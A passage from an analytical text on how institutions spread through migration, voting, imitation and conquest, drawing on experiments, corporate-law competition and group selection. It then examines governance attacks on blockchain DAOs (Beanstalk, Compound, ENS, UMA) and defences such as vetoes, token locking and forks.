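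Rival agencies have reason both to expose and to exaggerate one another's leniency. KBRA accuses Fitch of using the retracted figures to win business from smaller agencies. Publishing private ratings would let outsiders settle such arguments by comparing the ratings with later defaults. Policyholders would still have no say in which agency their insurer relies on, so regulators would have to decide which agencies' ratings can be used to set an insurer's capital requirements.

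## How institutions spread or disappear: migration, voting, imitation and conquest

Rating agencies compete to be accurate only when the people who choose an agency want accuracy. Courts, tax offices and whole communities also compete, and they may gain or lose members for reasons that have little to do with how well they support cooperation. An institution can spread because people vote for it or move to communities that have it, because other communities copy it, or because its members conquer their neighbours.

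### Growth between communities, decline within them

Suppose that communities with many willing taxpayers grow faster than others. Support for enforcement can still decline overall, because people who don't pay keep more of their money and their neighbours copy them. An equation that George Price, a chemist who took up evolutionary theory, published in 1970 separates the two effects. In words,

change in average support = effect of some communities growing faster than others + average change within communities

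In the notation of Frank (2018), in *The Price Equation Program*, this is

Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w* × Δ*p*)

where

- *p* is the share of taxpayers in a community, *p̄* is its average over the whole population, and Δ means the change over one period;
- *w* is how much a community grows relative to the average;
- Cov, the covariance, is positive if communities with more taxpayers tend to grow faster;
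- E is an average that counts larger communities more heavily.

The table shows two kinds of community over one period. They start with equal populations, and the share of taxpayers falls by two percentage points in every community.

| | High support | Low support | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Growth | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| Relative growth, *w* | 1.029 | 0.971 | 1 |
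| Share of population at the end | 51.4% | 48.6% | 100% |
| Taxpayers at the end | 78% | 18% | 48.9% |

The communities' shares of taxpayers lie 30 points above and below the average, and their relative growth lies 0.0286 above and below 1. Differences in growth between communities therefore raise the overall share of taxpayers by 0.30 × 0.0286, or about 0.9 points. Changes within communities lower it by 2 points, so the overall share falls by 1.1 points even though communities with more taxpayers grow faster.

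To halt the fall, the between-community part must reach 2 points. With average growth still at 5 percent, the growth gap must then be

2 × 1.05 × 0.02 / 0.30 = 0.14

or 14 points instead of six. For example, the high-support communities could grow by 12 percent while the others shrink by 2 percent.

The required gap also depends on how much communities differ in their share of taxpayers. If people had mixed until taxpayers made up 60 percent of some communities and 40 percent of others, the required gap would be 42 points. The advantage also shrinks as the faster-growing communities come to hold more of the population. Once they hold 90 percent, the original six-point gap adds only 0.3 points a period, because few people remain in the slower-growing communities.

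Communities can more easily address the decline in support within them. In most of the models described earlier, pool punishment must fine people who don't pay into the punishment fund. If such fines stop the two-point decline, overall support rises whenever high-support communities grow faster than the others.

The Price equation is true by definition, so it can't predict which effect will be larger. Some critics call it empty for that reason. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that it serves to define selection, and that it gives no reason to expect either groups or individuals to prevail in general. The equation also doesn't identify causes. *Beyond formal equivalence* points out that differences between individuals can make one group grow faster than another. If taxpayers are richer and have more children wherever they live, towns with many taxpayers will grow faster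 even if their institutions make no difference.

Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022), in *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, applied the equation to the video game Minecraft, whose players gather on independently run servers. Administrators install ready-made sets of rules, so the researchers could count each server's rules over time. They followed about 15,000 servers for two years and measured success by growth in membership. Rules that gave administrators more control and rules for passing information to players were both associated with faster growth. Rules about trade and about communication among players showed no reliable relationship with growth.

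Players may not have wanted more control, since larger servers may need more administration. Zhong and colleagues also note that they measured how many people a rule reached, not how satisfied those people were. They left out some 70,000 servers that lasted less than a month, where bad rules may have done the most damage.

### Moving to a community with sanctions

When people move to communities whose members earn more, a community grows by benefiting its members. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* builds this into the Price equation by letting each group's size change in proportion to its average payoff. But people can respond only to payoffs they have seen, so a good institution may fail to attract them if its payoffs are low at first.

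This happened in the German experiment that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in 2006 and that Lo Iacono and colleagues later repeated. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes it in detail. In each round, the 84 players chose between a community with rewards and punishments and one without.

In the first round, only 37 percent of players chose the community with sanctions, and they earned 38.1 tokens on average, compared with 44.4 in the community without sanctions. Free riders in the community without sanctions earned the most, 49.7 tokens, and more people copied them in the second round. Contributions in that community then collapsed, and from the fifth round on, high contributors in the community with sanctions earned more than free riders in the other. By the last round, 93 percent of players had chosen sanctions, and they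 achieved 96 percent of the possible gain from cooperation.

Much of the early cost fell on the roughly 13 percent of all players who gave at least 15 of their 20 tokens in the first round and also paid to punish low contributors. About 63 percent of the people who later moved to the community with sanctions helped them by punishing someone as soon as they arrived, although they would have earned more by leaving it to others.

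Punishing a free rider cost each contributor little when the group shared the expense. The shared fund multiplied contributions by 1.6, so a free rider among 11 full contributors earned 69.3 tokens before any punishment, compared with 52 for a contributor in a fully cooperative group. Each token spent on punishment took three from the free rider, so six tokens were enough to wipe out the gain of 17.3. The 11 contributors could cover that with about half a token each.

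In variations Gürerk tested, a community where members could only punish one another did as well as the one where they could both punish and reward. Where members could only reward one another, cooperation started fairly high but then declined. When new players learned how earlier groups had fared, more of them immediately joined the community with punishment, and they lost less to punishment while establishing cooperation.

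Players' early reluctance to choose sanctions was less consistent than their early losses under them. Lo Iacono and colleagues found that between 53 and 69 percent of players chose sanctions in the first round, depending on the laboratory. But in all seven laboratories, as in the original study, average earnings over the first four rounds were lower with sanctions than without. If players had needed sanctions to pay off within four rounds, migration would have favoured the worse institution, the one without sanctions.

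### Moving freely or voting once

An institution that benefits people only after many have joined is hard to establish if they join one at a time. In *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) compared free movement with a binding vote. In their experiment, 125 students in Kiel, in groups of five, chose between two authorities. Both fined people who didn't contribute to a public good, but the strict one also fined people who didn't pay the tax that funded the authority.

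The students first played 20 rounds to gain experience of both authorities. In the second half of this trial, they earned €0.63 a round under the lenient authority and €0.86 under the strict one. Ten groups then played 15 rounds in which each player could choose an authority every round. The other 15 groups voted once, by secret ballot, and the result bound everyone for all 15 rounds.

| | Free movement | Binding vote |
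|---|---|---|
| Groups where at least half chose the strict authority at first | 2 of 10 | 12 of 15 |
| Share of play under the strict authority | 35.6% | 80% |
| Average earnings per round | €0.64 | €0.86 |

The two percentages measure slightly different things. The 35.6 percent under free movement is the share of individual choices, while the 80 percent after a vote includes people who voted against the strict authority but had to live under it.

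The payoffs help explain why few people moved to the strict authority by themselves. Cooperation brought each contributor €1.05 before tax. A player alone under the strict authority couldn't play the game and received €0.40. Two players there could earn €0.75 each, and five could earn €0.90 each, because they shared the authority's fixed cost. Under the lenient authority, a player could earn the full €1.05 if somebody else paid the tax. A player who moved alone gave up that chance, whereas a vote moved all five players together.

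In questionnaires, players who could move freely said they had hoped everyone would eventually play fair without an authority. No group in that condition cooperated for all 15 rounds without paying taxes.

Gürerk's players moved towards stronger enforcement while most of Hilbe's avoided it, but the two groups faced different choices. Gürerk's players compared punishment with no punishment at all, and cooperation without it soon collapsed. In Hilbe's experiment, the lenient authority still worked whenever one person paid, so its weakness was harder to see. Gürerk's players also had 30 rounds to learn, while Hilbe's had only 15 in which they could move between authorities. The share of Hilbe's players choosing the strict authority was still rising, from 20 percent in the first five rounds to 55 percent in the last five. With more time, players might have moved to the better institution, after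 a long period of lower earnings.

Hilbe and colleagues suggest that the binding vote made people think about the long run and about the group. Their experiment can't separate these effects, because the vote was both collective and permanent. A condition in which each player made an individual choice for all 15 rounds could have separated them. All five players also had the same interests, whereas a real majority can vote for an institution that benefits its own members at a minority's expense. A binding vote makes that arrangement last too.

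### Companies that choose their law

American companies can choose which state's law governs relations between their managers and shareholders, so states can compete for the fees that companies pay. New Jersey led this market until 1913, when it tightened its company law under Governor Woodrow Wilson. Many companies then chose Delaware instead, and about two-thirds of the 500 largest are now incorporated there.

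William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that competition between states for company registrations was a race to the bottom. Managers propose where a company should register, so states that want the fees write laws that please managers at shareholders' expense.

Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose managers could legally exploit them. The company would find it harder to raise money, and a buyer could take it over cheaply and replace the managers. Managers would therefore prefer laws that investors trust. Roberta Romano added in *Law as a Product* (1985) that firms can rely on Delaware to keep its law up to date because the state depends so heavily on company fees.

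The dispute is about how much of the shareholders' loss reaches the managers. Suppose moving a company to a new law would bring its managers 2 million and cost its shareholders 10 million in total. Managers who own a tenth of the shares would lose 1 million on them and still gain by moving. If they own three-tenths, they would lose 3 million, so they would stay. Winter thought the fear of a takeover would have a similar effect to owning more shares.

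Romano found that share prices rose on average when companies changed their legal home. But companies often move when they are planning a merger or some other change, and investors may be reacting to those plans. In *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001), Robert Daines found that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere. Guhan Subramanian showed in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) that only small firms had this advantage in the 1990s, and that it vanished after 1996.

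The best evidence for Cary's side comes from takeover laws. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found in *Firms' Decisions Where to Incorporate* (2003) that states with more laws against hostile takeovers attracted and kept more companies. Such laws weaken the threat of takeover, which Winter expected to discipline managers. Romano, who generally viewed competition between states favourably, treated these laws as an exception. Bebchuk and Cohen also found that most companies register either at home or in Delaware, so states compete less intensely than the word "race" suggests.

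This competition seems to produce reasonable law where managers and investors want the same thing, such as quick and predictable courts. Where their interests conflict, it favours whoever can move the company. Tesla moved its legal home to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package. The following year, with other companies considering a move, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals between a company and its controlling shareholder.

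### Norms that spread from group to group

A community can also copy a prosperous neighbour's rules, or lose its own when a neighbour defeats it. Anthropologists call this cultural group selection, in which customs spread because the groups that hold them do better than others. It requires lasting differences between groups, as in the Price equation. Migration quickly erases genetic differences between neighbours, but customs can survive it because newcomers often adopt local ways. Many of Gürerk's players did this when they began to punish on arrival.

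In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records of small groups in New Guinea to estimate how fast the process could work. According to Turchin's summary of their data in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, a clan typically disappeared when it lost a war and most of its members scattered to relatives in other clans. Between 1.6 and 31.3 percent of groups disappeared per 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7 percent.

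Suppose groups with a useful norm never disappear, while groups without it disappear at the median rate. The survivors then divide and fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. Each generation, the ratio of groups with the norm to groups without it grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.167) = 1.2

For the norm to spread from a tenth of all groups to nine-tenths, the ratio of groups with the norm to groups without it must grow 81-fold, which takes 24 generations, or 600 years. At the highest rate of disappearance the spread takes about 290 years, and at the lowest about 6,800. If the norm only halves a group's risk of disappearing, the median case takes about 1,150 years. Soltis and colleagues concluded that a single norm was unlikely to spread this way in less than 500 to 1,000 years. That is fast enough to matter over the history of farming societies, but too slow to explain how an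 institution takes over within a lifetime.

Imitation can be much faster, because no group has to disappear. In a later model, Boyd and Richerson found that a norm can spread quickly if people copy neighbouring groups that are better off. But it can be hard to know what to copy. A village that sees its neighbours prosper may adopt their irrigation rules, their festivals or their chief's title, though perhaps only one of these helped them prosper. Zhong and colleagues likewise mention that server administrators may copy others because of proximity or because they don't know what else to do.

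The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012) that the comparison with natural selection explains little. People design many institutions, whereas mutations are random. Historians also call a society successful because it was large, rich or long-lived, not because it produced many copies of itself. Pinker's objection applies more to imitation than to the New Guinea data, which are counts of actual disappearances. Even there, a defeated clan loses all its customs together, so we can't tell from the record which of them contributed to its defeat.

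### War and the size of states

If stronger groups replace weaker ones, war could favour institutions that let very large numbers of people cooperate. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea with a simulation of Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. In the model, institutions that hold large societies together are burdensome, and societies tend to lose them over time. But societies with more of these institutions win more wars and impose them on the losers. War intensifies as chariots and cavalry spread, and mountains make conquest harder.

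Turchin reports in *Can Math Explain History* that a simulation of the spread of large states explained about two-thirds of the variation in the historical record, but only 16 percent without the spread of military technology. This is good evidence that military technology mattered, but weaker evidence about institutions, because cavalry could also help a ruler conquer a large territory whose people cooperated no better than their neighbours.

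Turchin argues that New Guinea had constant war but no states because the fighting took place at too small a scale. Audiences often raise such places as an objection, and New Guinea is a favourite example. Farming there is almost as old as in the Middle East, and in one group, the Mae Enga, an estimated 35 percent of men died from war-related causes. But clans destroyed other clans that shared their language and most of their customs, while mountains and forests protected larger cultural groups from one another. The island still has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests that few of these larger groups ever wiped out another.

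Clans that share most of their customs differ too little for the between-group term of the Price equation to matter, however often one clan replaces another. This reply makes sense, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If war counts only when it replaces whole cultures, researchers need to measure the scale of war independently of whether states emerged.

A 2020 study by Currie, Turchin and colleagues used distance from the Eurasian steppe, the home of mounted warfare, as a proxy for the intensity of war. Large societies were more common nearer the steppe and where farming had a longer history. The natural productivity of the land made no clear difference. However, trade and new ideas also travelled across the steppe, so distance from it may reflect more than war. The economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali argue instead that states arose where people grew cereals because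 rulers could easily seize stored grain, which implies that an early state could grow large by being effective at seizing goods.

Even if Turchin is right, war favours cooperation only as far as it helps a state fight. Suppose two states each produce 100 a year, and one taxes its people 10 to fund its army while the other taxes them 30. If the larger army wins, the higher tax spreads, even though it leaves people with 70 instead of 90. A ruler may need to treat people well enough that they fight and pay, but making them better off than that does not help the state win wars.

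### Who chooses and who pays

Migration comes closest to favouring institutions that benefit their members, because the people who choose an institution also live under it. It works best when newcomers can see the benefits early and can't shift the burdens onto others. Otherwise it can favour lenient institutions, as it did among Hilbe's players and perhaps in takeover law. Imitation favours visibly successful institutions, though their success may only be growth, and conquest favours institutions backed by greater force.

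A binding vote can favor institutions whose benefits appear only when everyone joins, but it works only if people stay in the group. Voters in Hilbe's experiment could sit out a round for €0.40, but they couldn't switch to the lenient authority. Residents who lose a town vote on taxes can move to the next town, and blockchain users can split the chain and keep the old rules.

Conquest removes such ways out along with the rival, and people inside the enlarged state can no longer compare its institutions with others nearby. Competition by force can therefore destroy the variety that migration and imitation need. (A later section asks whether competing enforcers tend to merge into one.)

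## Buying control of blockchain organisations

Many organisations that run on blockchains let anyone buy votes on the open market, so a buyer may be able to take one over with money alone, which can sometimes be borrowed.

### Votes on the open market

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep together. New transactions join the record in batches called blocks. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, which makes changes to old entries easy to detect. On Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to add the next block by doing laborious calculations. On Ethereum, the second most valuable blockchain, validators put down deposits of the chain's currency and vote on new blocks. Miners and validators do the work of choosing blocks instead of a bank, and they are paid for it.

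Ethereum also runs programs called smart contracts, which can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that manages such programs, and usually a shared treasury, by voting. Members typically get one vote for each token they hold. DAOs can't simply give each person one vote, because one person can open any number of anonymous accounts. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, cites an estimate that DAOs hold more than $30 billion.

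A proposal to a DAO often includes the code that will carry it out. If the proposal wins the vote, the code runs and the money moves, even if no court would have approved. DAOs are therefore a test of whether an institution can survive on its own rules, without a state to enforce them. A governance attack means gaining control of an organisation through its own voting rules to take its assets or change its rules. An attacker who buys most of the votes in a DAO can decide its proposals directly, and doesn't have to rely on anyone's silence as someone who bribes a judge does.

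### When buying a majority pays

The simplest attacker buys tokens, votes to take the treasury, and then sells the tokens at whatever price is left. This is profitable if

tokens needed × price × share of value lost on resale < value of the assets seized

The DAO's own tokens hardly count as assets here, because the attack makes them lose value too.

Suppose a DAO has issued 30 million tokens worth $10 each and holds $40 million in other currencies. Holders of only 5 percent of the tokens, or 1.5 million, usually vote. An attacker who buys 1.6 million tokens for $16 million can outvote them and take the $40 million. If the tokens then lose 60 percent of their value, the attacker loses $9.6 million on them and makes a net gain of $30.4 million.

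| How the attacker gets the votes | Tokens needed | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Buys them, and every token votes | 15 million | $90 million |
| Buys them, and 5 percent of tokens vote | 1.6 million | $9.6 million |
| Borrows them for a 2 percent fee | 1.6 million | $320,000 |
| Borrows them for a single transaction, for a 0.1 percent fee | 1.6 million | $16,000 |

The fees in the last two rows are only examples. Borrowing is so much cheaper because the borrower gives the tokens back and doesn't lose money when their price falls.

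Feichtinger and colleagues found that, on average, only about 5 percent of tokens were used to vote in the 26 DAOs they examined. In the example, full turnout would make the attack unprofitable, but a holder who skips a vote saves time and often a fee, while all holders share the risk of an attack. At Synthetify, a DAO that had become inactive, an attacker submitted more than 20 pointless proposals over two months to see whether anybody was paying attention. Nobody else voted, so the attacker passed a proposal whose hidden code emptied the treasury.

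Attackers may struggle to find enough tokens for sale, and large purchases push up the price. Feichtinger and colleagues checked one exchange and found that the tokens available exceeded the usual number of votes for only two DAOs, although other exchanges have more tokens for sale. Even so, 14 of the 28 incidents in their survey involved someone gaining or using control of a large number of tokens.

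The condition for a profitable attack has held at the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), a large organisation that gives blockchain accounts readable names. According to *A hidden threat to ENS*, an analysis by the research group blockful, its DAO held about $120 million in assets other than its own token in October 2024, while the tokens usually used to vote were worth about $24 million. At those prices, an attacker could have made a large profit even if the tokens had become worthless afterwards. By then, ENS had created a council that could veto such an attack.

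### Beanstalk: a majority for one transaction

The cheapest way to get votes is a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction fails, so the lender doesn't need collateral.

Beanstalk, a DAO that ran a digital currency meant to keep a stable value, let holders of two-thirds of the votes carry out an emergency proposal after a 24-hour wait. The attack in April 2022 took four steps:

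1. The attacker submitted a proposal that looked like a donation to Ukraine but contained code to transfer the platform's assets.
2. The attacker waited the required 24 hours.
3. On 17 April, the attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion and used it to get roughly 80 percent of the votes.
4. In the same transaction, the attacker approved the proposal, carried it out and repaid the loan.

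Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. The platform collapsed as a result, according to *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023).

Beanstalk's waiting period gave members a day to read the proposal, but the attacker did not hold a suspicious number of votes during that day. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) explains that the DAO let people vote with new tokens immediately. If the DAO had counted only tokens held when the proposal appeared, a loan lasting one transaction would have been useless.

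### Compound: a majority in the last half-hour

Compound is a DAO that runs a lending service. In May 2024, five accounts suddenly assigned 228,000 votes to a new delegate, someone who votes on behalf of other token holders. The delegate proposed moving 92,000 of Compound's COMP tokens into an investment vault run by a group called the Golden Boys. Voters rejected this proposal and a second one in July, as Haig reports in *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers*. The group's leader, known as Humpy, had already fought for control of another DAO, Balancer, in 2022.

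A third proposal asked for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million. The group behind it had more than 680,000 votes, including some 118,000 borrowed through Compound's own lending service, but opponents thought it had about 325,000. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that 82 percent of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes. The proposal passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636.

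Compound's rules delayed the transfer by two days. Its team threatened to use the delay to install a new voting contract that would ignore the delegate behind the proposal. Humpy cancelled the proposal in return for a plan to pay 30 percent of Compound's reserves each year to members who deposited their tokens. CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024) reported that the DAO would control this scheme. Compound later gave a group of trusted members the power to cancel malicious proposals.

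The group had bought about 564,000 tokens, worth some $27 million, more than the proposal would have transferred. But the token's price fell by only about 7 percent after the vote, so selling at that price would have lost the group about $1.9 million. Security researchers had also warned that the vault would gain the voting rights of any tokens it received. Another 499,000 votes would have given the group more than a million, far more than its opponents had gathered, so lasting control may have been worth more to the group than the money.

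The vote had followed the DAO's rules. Humpy denied trying to steal anything and said that a trust limited what the group could do with the tokens. The trading firm Wintermute had already questioned the value of the trust, because the DAO couldn't get the tokens back without the group's cooperation, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024).

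Another DAO, Indexed Finance, defended itself by threatening to destroy its own treasury. In November 2023, an attacker bought tokens over ten hours and narrowly lost a vote to take over the treasury. Members then proposed to lock up the money permanently. A second attacker arrived with more votes, but too late to vote down that proposal, which would take effect before the attacker could take the treasury. Neither side wanted the money to disappear, so the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000.

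### Token holders as judges

Polymarket lets people bet on future events and uses a system called UMA to decide who has won. Anyone can propose an answer by posting a $750 bond, and others have two hours to challenge it. If someone does, UMA token holders vote on the outcome.

In March 2025, bettors on Polymarket had put $7 million into a market on whether Ukraine would agree to an American minerals deal before April. The market settled on "yes" although the two countries hadn't reached an agreement. The implied chance of "yes" had risen from 9 to 100 percent between 24 and 25 March. One of the five largest voters on the outcome, with about 1.3 million tokens, had voted "yes". According to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution* (2025), Polymarket called the event "unprecedented" and admitted that the result was unexpected, but refused refunds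 because it didn't consider this a market failure.

UMA's supporters denied that this was an attack, and *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* reports that nobody seems to have made a large profit. The case therefore doesn't prove that someone bought a verdict to win a bet, but it does show that people could buy voting power over verdicts. An anonymous voter may also have money on the outcome.

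The temptation to buy votes grows with the size of the bets, while the number of votes needed to win stays the same. UMA also handled Polymarket's market on the 2024 American presidential election, which had reached $3.6 billion (Fortune, 2024), about 500 times the size of the minerals market. But a false verdict about an election would be much more obvious and could make UMA's tokens worthless. Buying votes is safer when the question is ambiguous, because few people can be sure that the verdict is wrong.

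### What it costs to keep miners honest

Smart contracts are only as secure as the blockchain that runs them. Someone with most of Bitcoin's computing power could pay for goods, then build a longer alternative chain that omits the payment and spend the same coins again. Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, relied on honest miners having most of that power. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, asks what it costs to make an attack unprofitable.

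Anyone can become a miner, so miners keep joining until their costs equal what they earn. If the chain pays *p* per block, honest mining therefore costs about *p* per block in total. Suppose an attack costs as much as *k* blocks of honest mining and brings in *V*. It is unprofitable only if *k* × *p* is greater than *V*, so the chain must pay

*p* > *V* / *k*

In Budish's main example for Bitcoin, *k* is 20. Miners have earned about $250,000 per block in recent years, which is enough to deter thefts of up to $5 million. To deter a theft of $1 billion, the chain would have to pay miners $50 million every ten minutes, or $2.6 trillion a year. Deterring a theft of $40 billion would cost as much as the world's economic output. The attacker also collects payments for the blocks in the new chain, which could bring the net cost of an attack close to zero under ideal conditions.

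The three guards in Hurwicz's circle protected a treasure worth ten times their total pay per period, because they would have lost all their future pay by stealing it. Miners who only cover their costs have no future profits to lose. A blockchain without legal support also lacks two advantages of law enforcement that Budish describes: police can protect many banks at once, since robbers rarely attack them all on the same day, and the threat of prison deters people without having to imprison them.

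Budish suggests that Bitcoin has nevertheless survived because miners use specialised chips, worth about $12.5 billion by his estimate, that are useless for almost anything else. An attack that destroyed confidence in Bitcoin would also destroy the value of the attacker's chips. This makes an attack thousands of times more expensive, but only because the currency would collapse, which would ruin honest users too. Someone who had bet on a lower price could profit from the collapse.

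### Deposits that the chain can destroy

Budish first circulated his argument in 2018. Gui, Hortaçsu and Tudón replied in *A Memo on the Proof-of-Stake Mechanism* (2018) that validators who put down deposits have much more to lose than miners. A chain can destroy a cheating validator's deposit without harming anyone else's. Ethereum switched from miners to validators in 2022.

An Ethereum block becomes final only when validators with at least two-thirds of all deposits sign it. To spend the same money twice, an attacker needs two conflicting blocks to become final. Validators with at least a third of the deposits must therefore sign both, and their signatures prove that they did. Suppose validators have deposited $30 billion and earn 3 percent a year. The chain then pays them $900 million a year, while an attack puts at least $10 billion of deposits at risk.

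Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, prove that a chain can punish an attacker by destroying their deposit, but only if messages reach other validators within a known time. Otherwise, the attacker may withdraw the deposit first. The attacker must also have less than two-thirds of the deposits, because with more than that they control the process that is supposed to punish them.

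Validators with a third of the deposits can also stop the chain by refusing to sign. Silence doesn't prove guilt, because a computer may simply have failed, so Ethereum takes money from silent validators slowly. Budish calculates that halting it for a day would cost an attacker 0.09 percent of the honest validators' deposits, and a week would cost 4.7 percent. In his view, deterring these halts or a two-thirds attacker would probably require outside help, such as courts, if Ethereum became important to global finance. (The next section covers what users can do by splitting or freezing a chain.)

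### Delays and vetoes

Many DAOs still lack basic safeguards. In July 2026, Pahari and colleagues published a study of 48 large DAOs selected in May 2024. Only four had rules to prevent last-minute votes from deciding the outcome before others could respond. Fifteen had nobody who could stop a malicious proposal. In seven, including the large exchange Uniswap, people could buy votes freely, cast them at the last minute and face no veto, the same three weaknesses that Humpy's group had exploited at Compound. Some of these DAOs may have changed their rules since May 2024, but such attacks continue. BonkDAO lost about $20 million to a malicious proposal in July 2026.

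Blockchain organisations have different rules to guard against late votes. Lido, which manages deposits for Ethereum validators, allows only votes against a proposal on the last day of voting. Others extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches the minimum number of votes late. Either rule would probably have stopped the attack on Compound, according to Pahari and colleagues. But Lido's rule also makes good proposals harder to pass, and extensions slow decisions.

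A delay before voting lets opponents gather support, while a delay before a proposal's code runs lets users withdraw their money. Both slow the response to an emergency. Beanstalk had created its fast procedure to repair faults quickly, and the attacker used that procedure. A delay is also of limited use if nobody can cancel the proposal. At ENS, a vote to cancel an attack would always have finished after the attack itself.

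Vetoes have a better record. Pahari and colleagues counted ten attacks in which someone acquired enough tokens to threaten a DAO. Five failed, each because a trusted person or group could stop the proposal. But at Yuan Finance, an attack succeeded because the person with the veto didn't use it. Vetoes also cost money if a DAO pays people to stay alert. *Renewing the Community Multisig* (cylon and PGov, 2025) proposed a budget of $126,000 a year for seven members of Compound's emergency group.

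The greater risk is that someone will capture or misuse the veto. ENS gave it to a council of eight, and any four members could cancel a proposal during a two-day wait. The council couldn't spend money or make proposals, and its power expired after two years. In June 2026, ENS co-founder Nick Johnson, who held about half of the votes then available, voted against renewing the veto. The renewal failed by 3.86 million votes to 1.14 million.

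Johnson had also assigned his votes to himself to support a plan that would move the DAO's treasury to a foundation. A council member had called the plan "treasury capture" and said he would prepare a veto. Johnson said he supported having a council, but not its current members. In July, ENS voters approved a new council that included Johnson. Five of its eight members must now agree to a veto (ENS, 2026). The expiry date protects ENS from a council that abuses its power, but it also lets a large token holder remove a council that would block their plans.

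### Locked tokens and one vote per person

Some DAOs give votes only to people who lock up their tokens. Curve, a currency exchange, gives more votes to those who lock them for longer. Locking stops attackers from voting with flash loans and forces them to keep their tokens while the price falls. In the earlier example, an attacker who can't sell might lose the full $16 million instead of $9.6 million. That is still less than the $40 million treasury, so locking alone may not be enough. Locking also ties up honest members' savings and has encouraged a market in which people pay token holders for their votes. A cap on what one proposal can spend may work better in this example. With a $5 million cap, the attack would lose money unless the attacker could repeat it, but the DAO would need several votes to fund any large project.

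Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has long criticised voting by coin because it makes votes cheap to buy. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, he argues that small holders have little to lose from an attack and little influence over the result, so it can be rational for them to sell their votes cheaply. Suppose a member has 1,000 tokens worth $10,000 and would lose $6,000 in a successful attack. If their vote has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, selling it costs them only 60 cents on average. At that price, an attacker could buy 1.6 million votes from 1,600 such members for $960. Delegates can also be cheap to bribe because they may own few of the tokens they vote with, although a well-known delegate has a reputation to lose.

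This danger has so far been smaller in practice. Only four of the 28 incidents in the survey involved paying for votes without buying the tokens. Researchers have built prototypes of secret vote-buying schemes, but Feichtinger and colleagues knew of none in use.

Buterin has discussed alternatives to giving each coin one vote. A DAO could give each person one vote, or use quadratic voting, in which a person's votes equal the square root of their tokens. Under quadratic voting, an attacker with 1.6 million tokens would have only about 1,265 votes. But if the attacker could split the tokens among 1.6 million fake accounts, each account would have one vote, and the attacker would have 1.6 million votes in total. Both systems therefore need a reliable way to check that each account belongs to a different person.

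Identity checks take away members' anonymity and exclude people who can't or won't prove who they are. Someone also has to run the checks, and an attacker who gained control of them could create fake voters instead of buying votes. Real people can still sell their votes. Optimism, another blockchain project, has divided power between a house with one vote per token and a house with one vote per approved citizen. When a decision needs the approval of both houses, an attacker can't win it by buying tokens alone, but honest members also have to win both votes.

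## Forks, freezes and rollbacks on blockchains

Vetoes and locked tokens make it harder to take over a blockchain organisation, but they don't help its members once somebody has succeeded. Unlike the customers of a captured regulator, those members can still copy the rules and records, leave out whoever took over, and carry on somewhere else.

A hard fork is a change to a blockchain's rules that old software rejects. The chain stays whole if everyone installs the new software, but if some refuse, it splits into two chains with a common history. Anyone who held 100 coins before the split then holds 100 on each chain and can wait to see which one other people use. This makes leaving easier than it is for a marketplace seller who loses every customer by moving alone.

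### What the dissenters can take with them

| | Does it come along? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Software and rules | Yes | Anyone who can copy them |
| Balances in the chain's own coin | Yes, except any the dissenters leave out | Whoever writes the new version |
| Miners or validators | Only those who switch | Each of them |
| Dollar-backed tokens | The tokens do, the dollars don't | The company that issues them |
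| Assets on other chains or in banks | No | Whoever holds them |
| The old name and exchange listings | Not automatically | Mainly the exchanges |

A dollar-backed token such as USDC is a company's promise to pay a dollar. A fork doubles the number of tokens but not the dollars in the company's bank account, so the company has to choose which chain's tokens it will honour. When Ethereum replaced its miners with validators in 2022, some miners planned to keep the old version running. Circle and Tether, which issue the two largest dollar tokens, said they would support only the new version.

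A DAO's treasury also stays behind when members fork it. They can copy the voting program, but the $40 million in the earlier example remains under the old one. Nouns, a DAO that auctions digital art, solved this by letting dissatisfied members leave with their share of the money. In September 2023 the holders of more than half its tokens left with about $27 million. Some of them had bought tokens for less than the matching share of the treasury, just to collect the difference. A right to leave with the assets can drain an organisation even if nobody has captured it.

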